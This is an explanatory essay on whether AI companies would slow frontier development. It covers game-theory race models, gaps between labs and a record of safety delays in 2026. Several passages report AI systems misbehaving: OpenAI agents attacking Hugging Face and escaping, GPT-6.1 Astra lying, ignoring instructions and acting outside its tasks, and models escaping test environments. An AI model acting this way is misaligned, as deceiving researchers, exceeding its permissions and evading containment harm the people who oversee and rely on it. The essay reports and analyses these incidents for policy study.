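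Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomes "deliberate pacing" but says that AI "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities." If the leading companies set the pace together, they might reduce the risk of losing control of AI while increasing their own power over everyone else. That is a reason to give outsiders authority over any slowdown, which the market alone would not do.

Amodei, Huang and Burry all have something to gain in this dispute. Huang's company, Nvidia, earns more when AI companies buy more chips, and Burry had disclosed bets against Nvidia's shares the year before. Huang's financial interest is as good a reason to ignore his reassurance as Amodei's is to ignore his warning.

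## Would one company's halt slow the field?

Clark describes slowing AI as a collective action problem, and Yudkowsky believes that if one company stopped, others would take over the work. Both views are predictions about what rivals would do, and no leading developer has stopped for long enough to test them. But game theory can show what the predictions assume, and measurements of the gaps between companies give a rough idea of how long one company's halt could hold the others back.

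### How a rival would respond

The rival's response depends on whether the companies are in a stag hunt, also called an assurance game, or a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game with simpler invented numbers, two companies each score 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it scores 0 and the other scores 3. With *p* again as the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down gives a company a higher expected score only if 4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* > 2/3.

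If racing alone scores 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is more than the 4*p* from slowing down, whatever the value of *p*. Both companies would still prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race.

Suppose one company stops first, and its rival can see that it has. In the assurance game, the rival now chooses between 4 for slowing down and 3 for racing, so it slows down too, and the whole field slows. In the prisoner's dilemma, it chooses between 4 for slowing down and 5 for racing, so it races and takes the lead.

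A company that knew it was in an assurance game would therefore have no reason to wait for its rival. In practice, it has to guess whether its rival would follow. If both would otherwise race and score 2, stopping first is worth the risk only if the company thinks its rival is more likely than not to follow. If three rivals all had to follow, it would need to be about 80% sure that each would. An agreement that binds nobody until everyone has signed would avoid this risk.

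### How a shared risk of extinction changes the game

These scores leave out extinction, which would be terrible for both companies no matter who caused it. Suppose we start from the prisoner's dilemma and score a disaster as −10 for each company.

If the chance of disaster is 40% whether one company races or both do, racing alone scores 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1. A joint slowdown scores 4, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which each company does best to slow down if the other does. Slowing down is then the better choice for a company that sees at least a 19% chance of its rival doing the same. But a company that is sure its rival will race should race too, because it faces the same danger either way and would rather not lose.

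If each of the two companies instead adds 20 percentage points to the chance of disaster by racing, one that stops alone cuts that chance from 40% to 20%. Slowing down is then the better choice for each company, whatever its rival does.

| Assumptions | Both slow down | Races alone | Slows down alone | Both race | Slowing down is better if the rival's chance of slowing down is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
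| Small gain from racing alone, no disaster | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | above 67% |
| Large gain from racing alone, no disaster | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | never enough |
| Large gain, 40% chance of disaster if anyone races | 4 | −1 | −4 | −2.8 | above 19% |
| Large gain, 20% chance of disaster for each company that races | 4 | 2 | −2 | −2.8 | anything |

A leader who sincerely fears extinction can still have good reason to race if stopping would barely reduce the danger. The choice also depends on how much worse the leader considers extinction than losing. A company that dreads a rival's victory almost as much as extinction will keep racing even if its own halt would make everyone safer.

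### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes hostility of this kind in one of the first formal models of an AI race. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

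A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* measures the team's hostility towards its rivals. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss balance, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. With *μ* = 1 and two fully hostile teams, each takes half of the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%, rising to 80% with five teams.

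Each team cuts corners only because the others might, and the teams gain nothing from all this risk. The most capable team wins, as it would have if every team had taken full precautions.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the winner chooses its safety by looking over its shoulder. It takes precautions equal to Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, or full precautions if that is more than 1. A team with a large lead can afford to be careful, while one with a rival just behind it takes almost no precautions. The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2, so that skill matters more than it did in the last example:

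| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more hostility and more information usually raise the risk here. One exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams then make the race slightly safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

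The model supports the campaigners' hope that one company's exit would make the rest more careful, because its teams take more care when there are fewer of them. But it assumes that the race has one finish line and one winner, and that each team decides only once how careful to be. AI companies can change course every month, and their systems can do harm before any company wins, as when one of OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face.

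### What makes cooperation more likely

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written while they were at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield doubt that AI development has a finish line. They think it may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and point out that in many industries companies that enter a market later do better, because they can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. If coming first is worth little, companies have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

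They list five factors that help companies cooperate on safety:

1. The companies trust one another.
2. They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
3. A company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much.
4. A company that takes advantage of the others' restraint doesn't gain much.
5. They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Trust corresponds to *p* in the assurance game, and the other factors correspond to its four scores. Improving any one of those scores by one point (for example, from 0 to 1 for the company that slows down alone) lowers the confidence each company needs from 67% to 50%. Companies and governments can therefore make a slowdown more likely by improving these scores, as well as by persuading people to trust their rivals.

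Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot by reaching the market first, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and customers hold those companies responsible for their failures. AI companies are held responsible for far less of the harm they might do, so they have weaker reasons to hold back.

### When selfish companies would slow down anyway

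*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written in response to Amodei's September essay, presents the most relevant recent model. In it, two firms care only about their own profits and can change their development speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction *g* of full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A pause doesn't remove this risk immediately, because existing models stay dangerous until safety knowledge catches up.

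The firms race when the risk is low, but only restraint is stable when it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Two firms that are level with each other and with safety earn more by pacing together than by racing together if the risk from racing, as a constant yearly rate, is at least (1 − *g*) times the growth rate of their profits in a joint race. This condition does not establish whether either firm would be tempted to break away.

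If safety advances at half of full speed and racing firms' profits grow by 40% a year, pacing together pays when the risk is above 20% a year. Christiano's 50% chance over three years amounts to about 23% a year, so firms that believed him would gain from restraint even if they cared only about money. The bottom of Hubinger's range, a 10% chance, is about 1% a year when spread over ten years, and firms that believed this and cared only about money would race. Firms that also cared about the people who might die would hold back at lower levels of risk.

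In the model's cautious equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up with the leader. The leader moves to a chosen distance ahead of safety, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. So a selfish leader will sometimes pause while its rival is still racing, which the simple two-company game can't show. The leader can do this because it gives up only its lead and can start again once that is gone.

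This model also qualifies the finding that information makes races more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms have more trouble sustaining restraint when they can hide their newest capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a large lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues get the opposite result because the teams in their model choose once and can use information only to judge how much safety they need to give up. AI companies choose repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide here, and openness about unreleased AI systems should help companies sustain restraint.

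Neither model proves that a shared danger will restrain anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region," in which firms rush to invest and deploy even though they expect to lose by it. It assumes that the first company to succeed takes nearly everything, so a company that came second would be ruined anyway. Whether a company holds back therefore depends largely on whether it can survive coming second. Most frontier companies have done so at some point, but executives who expect recursive self-improvement may think they would not survive losing the next race.

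*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also offers some evidence about how followers behave. People chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, with a one-in-five chance of the game ending after each further round. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. People playing a laboratory game have little at stake, but the result gives some reason to expect that companies behind a paused leader would use the time to catch up.

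### How far apart the companies are

If rivals keep going, a leader's halt can hold back the frontier only until one of them matches its best model. Among American companies, that would not take long. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei saying they are "rarely more than a few months apart," so he considers even a six-week delay substantial. He has some interest in making the delay sound large, but the companies' recent history supports him.

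One company's halt is unlikely to stop the field for long, because the lead changes hands easily. OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in 2024 and then took the lead. Anthropic caught up after its own progress accelerated in late 2025. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, describes this shift using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

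Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are somewhat further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each open model's lag on a given date as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

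Such figures depend on when they are measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day every day since. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind at launch. Raschka's comparison also leaves out unreleased models, so the leaders' real advantage could be larger.

The gap also varies by skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open model at hacking and related tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of tasks models can complete. It also estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5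 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though trends this steep seldom continue unchanged.

Because the strongest open models are Chinese, these estimates also give a rough measure of the gap between the United States and China: three to seven months. Amodei's estimate, rarely more than six to twelve months, is a little higher, perhaps because he is allowing for unreleased models or for weaknesses that tests miss. Test scores can make trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are, but the Chinese models are also useful in practice. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that generate Anthropic's revenue of more than $65 billion a year.

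### What a month's lead is worth

A three-month lead matters more when the technology is advancing faster. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen in training.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Taken at face value, these rates mean that a one-month lead now gives about the same advantage in loss as a seven-month lead did in 2025.

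That is probably too much. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The company was improving its models mainly through later stages of training in those years, so the slow period makes the recent one look more dramatic. For example, Lorica reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

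The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the recent fall is partly a one-off. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the pace of 2026 would not last, and it would be fairer to average the fall over the whole period since late 2022. That average is roughly 0.047 a year, about twice the slow rate instead of seven times.

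Broader measures of capability also point to a smaller change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indexes do not show the sudden break seen in OpenAI's loss. To explain the gap, METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold on the Epoch index, at different times.

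Evidence from inside Anthropic also fits a doubling there. The company's scaling policy defines "dramatically accelerated" progress as at least twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), thinks METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that it has already met this definition. Outsiders can't fully check the assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the removal and Anthropic's stated reason, which was that the evidence could help other developers go faster.

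A month's lead in late 2026 therefore probably equals about two months of progress at the earlier pace. A high estimate of seven months applies only to pretraining at OpenAI. A leader that stops now gives up more capability for each month of delay than it would have a year or two ago. Its rivals would not necessarily take longer to catch up, though, because they must have sped up as well. In Raschka's figures, open models were two to six months behind at launch in 2024 and 2025, and they still are.

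### A halt by the leader and a halt by a follower

Suppose the leading company is three months ahead and stops training. The frontier then stands still for three months if its closest rival is advancing as fast as the leader was, or six months if the rival is half as fast. The delay would be shorter if the rival already had a better model that it had not released. One company's halt would therefore slow the field, but with the leads measured in late 2026, the direct effect would probably be a delay of a few months at most.

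A halt by the leading company would slow its rivals in some ways. Rivals learn from the leader's published methods, and some train their own models on its outputs, so they would lose a source of new techniques and training data. They might also slow down once they had caught up, because matching an existing model is easier than building a better one, and investors and customers would no longer compare them with a leader that kept improving.

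Other effects would shorten the delay, particularly if the company closed instead of pausing. Its researchers and chips would then end up at other companies, as Yudkowsky expects. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation in which the speed of software progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. By this equation, a rival that gained 20% more labor and 50% more compute would advance about a third faster. A company that wanted its halt to slow the field would therefore do better to keep its staff and chips and use them for safety research, as the LessWrong proposal for a three-month pause recommends.

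If a follower halted, the leader would still advance the frontier, but it could become more careful. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the winner's precautions depend on its lead over the runner-up. With five fully hostile teams and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is 83%. If the runner-up drops out, the leader's average lead doubles and the risk falls to 67%. If the leader drops out instead, the old runner-up takes over with a rival just as close behind it on average, so the risk stays at 83%. The risk also stays the same if a team further back drops out.

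These percentages are only illustrations, and the model ignores the months that a leader's halt would gain. Even so, the second-placed company may have more influence than it thinks. If it halted, a leader that had justified its speed by pointing to the company behind it would lose that excuse, at least until the next company caught up.

If a company behind the leaders stopped, it would have little effect on them unless it made open-weight models. Smaller developers build on those models, so a halt by their maker would slow many companies that had not agreed to stop.

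## What companies have given up for safety

No leading developer has stopped development for long, but several have kept a finished model from the public, and two of them delayed training in 2026. These cases give some idea of how much the companies that warn of extinction will give up to prevent it.

Nearly all the safety delays before the summer of 2026 affected only the release of models. A company that withholds a finished model loses sales, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one. Delaying training also reduces the company's lead and makes more capable models arrive later.

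In each case below, the company acted without waiting for its rivals or for a law. The costs are rough estimates.

| Case | What the company delayed | How long | Main reason given | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 (2019) | Release of the full model | 9 months | Fake news, spam and abuse | Small |
| Google, LaMDA (2021–23) | Public access | Nearly 2 years | Safety, accuracy and reputation | Large in hindsight |
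| Anthropic, first Claude (2022–23) | Release | Under a year | Safety research first, and not speeding up the field | Large in hindsight |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2022–23) | Release | About 7 months | Safety testing and fear of a race | Moderate |
| Anthropic, Mythos (2026) | General release | About 4 months | Hacking ability | Large |
| OpenAI, its most capable models (2026) | Training and evaluation | Probably weeks | The Hugging Face attack | Moderate |
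| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Release | Canceled, with a successor in November | Deception and unauthorized actions | Small to moderate |
| Anthropic, next model (2026–27) | Pretraining | At least 6 weeks | Security and alignment | Moderate to large |
| Anthropic, each new frontier model (from 2026) | Use in research on capabilities | 14 days | Avoiding full recursive self-improvement | Small |

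### Early delays to release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two Brown University graduate students had already published a replica, built with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019, so it lost little by waiting, and the publicity may have been worth more than the lost time.

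Google announced a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but declined to open it to the public. Two engineers who had worked on it left that year and founded their own chatbot company. In December 2022, after ChatGPT came out, Google's executives told employees that a mistake would hurt Google's reputation more than a startup's. That is a sensible reason for caution even for a company with no fear of extinction. Google then released its own chatbot, Bard, less than four months after ChatGPT.

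When Anthropic decided in the spring of 2022 to keep the first Claude for research, nobody there could have known how large a sacrifice it would seem in hindsight. ChatGPT launched about half a year later and, by one estimate, reached about 100 million monthly users within two months, many of whom Anthropic might have had. But a decision is evidence of what people believe only in proportion to the loss they expected. The episode is better evidence on whether restraint by one company holds back the rest, and ChatGPT's launch suggests that it does not.

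OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent about seven months testing and adjusting it with help from more than 50 outside experts. In its published account of the model's risks, it said it took so long partly because it feared a race that would lower safety standards. But during those months it started such a race by releasing ChatGPT, which was built on an older model. Microsoft also put an early version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine five weeks before the official launch.

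OpenAI has since had smaller delays. In March 2024 it showed a model that could clone a person's voice from a 15-second recording, but gave only a few partners access. In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of an open-weight model to allow more safety tests, because nobody can recall a model's weights after publishing them. OpenAI released the model less than a month later.

### Mythos

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, it gave outside access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*.

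The Mythos delay is the most expensive release delay that a company has knowingly chosen. Anthropic was already selling models to businesses, so it could estimate the revenue it was giving up, and it had rivals a few months behind. But it also had other reasons to be careful, since it would have faced lawsuits and an angry government if criminals had used Mythos to shut down a hospital in its first week on the market. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's sacrifices cost it a lot, but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled it to make several of them, partly in ways the public could not see.

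The delay gave defenders a little time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Constantin reports that Anthropic said in October that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. That was at most eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos.

While Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, its own researchers could use it, and the company kept working on better models. Withholding Mythos therefore reduced the danger of misuse but did little about recursive self-improvement inside the company, which worries Hubinger more.

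### OpenAI's pause and the canceled model

OpenAI paused both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Few companies have ever admitted to pausing training for safety. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman later said the pause had put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, as summarized in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

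The pause was probably short. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI said it was concerned about both the attack and early evidence that its coming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. By 1 September it had run more evaluations and concluded that it was. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra that month.

OpenAI's pause is only weak evidence of what its leaders believe about extinction, because a company that had never worried about extinction would also have stopped to find out how hundreds of its agents had escaped. But OpenAI stopped training its best models and was still at the frontier a few weeks later, so the fear that any pause means losing the race is exaggerated, at least for short pauses.

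Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical," its highest danger rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a Critical model as one that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards but did not stop OpenAI from releasing the model.

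On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected the model to work much better without human help, but in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks.

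OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, but lost perhaps a month by doing so, because it had planned to release the model in October and released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It could still sell GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. The canceled model lied to its users and opened apps without permission, which made it a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so even a company indifferent to safety might have canceled it. The timing was also convenient, as AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the next day, according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

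The cancellation still deserves some credit. Many software companies would have released a flawed product and fixed it later, and OpenAI had been under pressure to release models quickly. In November the company said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*). By then it was monitoring most uses of its models inside and outside the company, including every internal use that involved tools.

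Companies sometimes delay a release because a government asks them to. In June 2026 the Trump administration, citing security concerns, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with approval for each customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The request is evidence that a government can slow a release without passing a law, but outsiders can't tell from it what OpenAI would have done alone.

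### Anthropic's steps in November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining for its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. The company would use the time to improve the models' alignment and make their weights harder to steal. He said no incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The delay applies to training, though some reports, including Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describe it as a delay to a release.

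If Anthropic's closest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up about half of Anthropic's lead. The delay is a better test of sincerity than OpenAI's summer pause because nothing had gone wrong that Anthropic was obliged to fix, so a company indifferent to safety would have had much less reason to delay.

However, outsiders cannot easily tell how much time Anthropic has lost. When StanislavKrym (2026) quoted the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a commenter asked whether it was "safety-washing." Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on their later training anyway. If that training had needed four of the six weeks, the real delay would be two weeks. Another commenter replied that somebody inside would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. The embedded evaluators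 could also check, and Johnson reports that Anthropic already has three groups of them, from METR, SecureBio and Accenture.

Anthropic announced several other steps at the same time, described by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*:

- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.
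- It had moved dozens of technical employees from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.
- It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

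The 14-day wait will delay research very little at first. If a new model would make researchers 20% faster, the formula given earlier puts the delay at 14 × (1 − 1/1.2), or a little over two days per model. Safety and security researchers can use the new model immediately, so the rule gives them a small head start. Even if new models made research many times faster, the delay could never exceed 14 days per model.

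Moving the staff may well set the company back more than the other steps, though the delay to pretraining got the headlines. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the first group moved indefinitely and came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) teams. Suppose 150 people left a capabilities staff of 1,000, a number invented for illustration. By Tadepalli's equation, which relates the speed of software progress to labor and computing power, research would slow by about 9%, so the company would lose roughly a month of progress every year until it hired replacements.

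The pause in general release also delayed some launches, but Anthropic was soon selling new models again, introducing Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while staff strengthened their monitoring and controls. This is unusual because it limits what the company's own researchers can do, whereas holding back Mythos mainly restricted the public.

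Parekh notes that Amodei calls Anthropic's steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on 19 November. Pressure from these critics might explain why Anthropic acted when it did, but it gave up just as much whatever its motive.

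### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

None of these three companies appears to have announced a comparable training delay, although Google and Meta had a similar reason for one. According to Johnson, their models were among those that escaped internal test environments in the summer of 2026.

Google has been slow to give the public some of its models. When it announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, only selected users could try it at first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, blames this on Google's marketing, and restricting access is a sacrifice for safety only if safety is the reason. Hassabis has said he would support a pause if everyone joined, but his company has so far not paused alone.

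Meta withheld a speech generator called Voicebox in June 2023 because people might misuse it. This was a real precaution, but Voicebox was not a frontier model and no important Meta business depended on it. Meta kept releasing the weights of its main language models for anyone to download.

The closest xAI has come to giving something up for safety was in January 2026, when it restricted Grok's image tools. Users had been making sexualized pictures of real women and children, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot. xAI was responding to governments and a scandal rather than acting early and alone.

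Companies can delay a model without telling anyone, and some probably have. But a company that made a large sacrifice for safety would usually have good reason to publicize it, because doing so would reassure regulators and attract cautious employees. These three have publicized no such sacrifice, which is modest evidence that they have given up less than Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Promises and tests that fell short

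The best-known failure to deliver resources promised for safety is OpenAI's. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to that and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

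The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023. By the company's own figures, its computing power grew from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 amount is 0.04 gigawatts, which would have been about 2% of the total by 2025. OpenAI failed to keep the promise even as the share it required shrank each year, which is stronger evidence about its priorities than failing to keep a ruinously expensive promise would have been.

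Testing has also become hurried. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet its launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with its newest models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

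OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That is plausible, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight. But automated tests mainly find problems their designers thought of, and people probing a model by hand need time to find the others.

Several companies have published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later, which led 60 British politicians to accuse the company of breaking an international pledge. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI published its report on Grok 4 only after researchers at rival companies complained.

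Late reports matter because publishing on time requires little sacrifice. A company that would give up months of its lead to avoid a catastrophe should have no trouble meeting a publication deadline. A late report does not prove that the tests were bad, and it rarely makes anyone less safe at the time.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

In October 2026, people outside Anthropic argued with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about this record in unusual detail. Anthropic had shared a draft AI safety law with Congress, and when the draft leaked, critics attacked it for overriding parts of state law. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI thought the company's response was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. On 19 October he posted nine reasons he doubted Anthropic, and Amodei answered two days later. Mowshowitz gives both lists.

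| Calvin's complaints | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is designing its own chips. It has made $500 billion in deals for computing power. Claude now leads 26% of its AI development tasks. It spends heavily on computing to speed up AI research. | These are ordinary business and began before he called for a slower pace. |
| It dropped its promise to stop or slow down alone if it could not show that risks were low. It also wrote a second, weaker framework that puts no binding limits on internal use. | The company needed the flexibility. |
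| It told Congress that a misconfiguration best explained incidents in which Claude hacked strangers. It commented that "you can't do safety from second place." It shared the draft law. | It could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility. |

Buying chips and automating research are ordinary business for an AI company, but they also speed up the AI race, so calling them ordinary is a weak answer. Anthropic started on both before September, but Amodei could have reduced its spending on automated research once he had decided that AI was advancing too fast. When he wrote his reply, he had not announced that he would.

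His answer on the third group was more candid than chief executives' answers usually are. Anthropic also withdrew its explanation to Congress. This matters because elected officials will rely on companies' accounts of such incidents when they decide whether to slow the industry.

Amodei then listed these nine decisions from the previous year:

| Decision | What Anthropic gave up | Did it slow AI development? |
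|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law | Political goodwill | No |
| Strict safeguards against biological weapons | Some customers | No |
| Holding back Mythos | Revenue and part of its lead | It delayed a release |
| Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Political goodwill | No |
| Its clash with the Department of War | Government business | No |
| Supporting export controls on chips | Political goodwill | Perhaps, in China |
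| Refusing to sell to companies controlled from China | Revenue | Probably not |
| Publishing long safety reports | Staff time and some secrecy | No |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Shareholders' wealth | No |

Some of these were clearly expensive. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and in early 2026 the administration told federal agencies to stop using its products. An executive told the Financial Times in 2025 that refusing Chinese-controlled customers would cost the low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Constantin reports that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it, and that biologists joke about how strict they are.

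But seven of the nine lost Anthropic money or political goodwill and left it free to train the next model as fast as it could. Export controls slow Chinese developers, which protects Anthropic's lead. Only the Mythos delay held back one of Anthropic's own models, and it delayed only the release. So in October, Calvin could still have said that Anthropic had given up nearly everything except speed. The delay Anthropic announced six weeks later is the best answer to that criticism so far, and critics like him may have influenced it.

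### What came out after 12 September

By early December, 12 weeks had passed since the heads of four leading companies endorsed a slower pace. In the table below, only Anthropic's entry includes a delay to training.

| Company | Released or announced after 12 September | Publicly held back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (September), GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | GPT-6.1 Astra |
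| Google | Gemini 4 Argon (October), Gemini 4 Carbon (October, selected users), Gemini 4 Neon (November) | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (November) | Some launches, and the pretraining of its next model |
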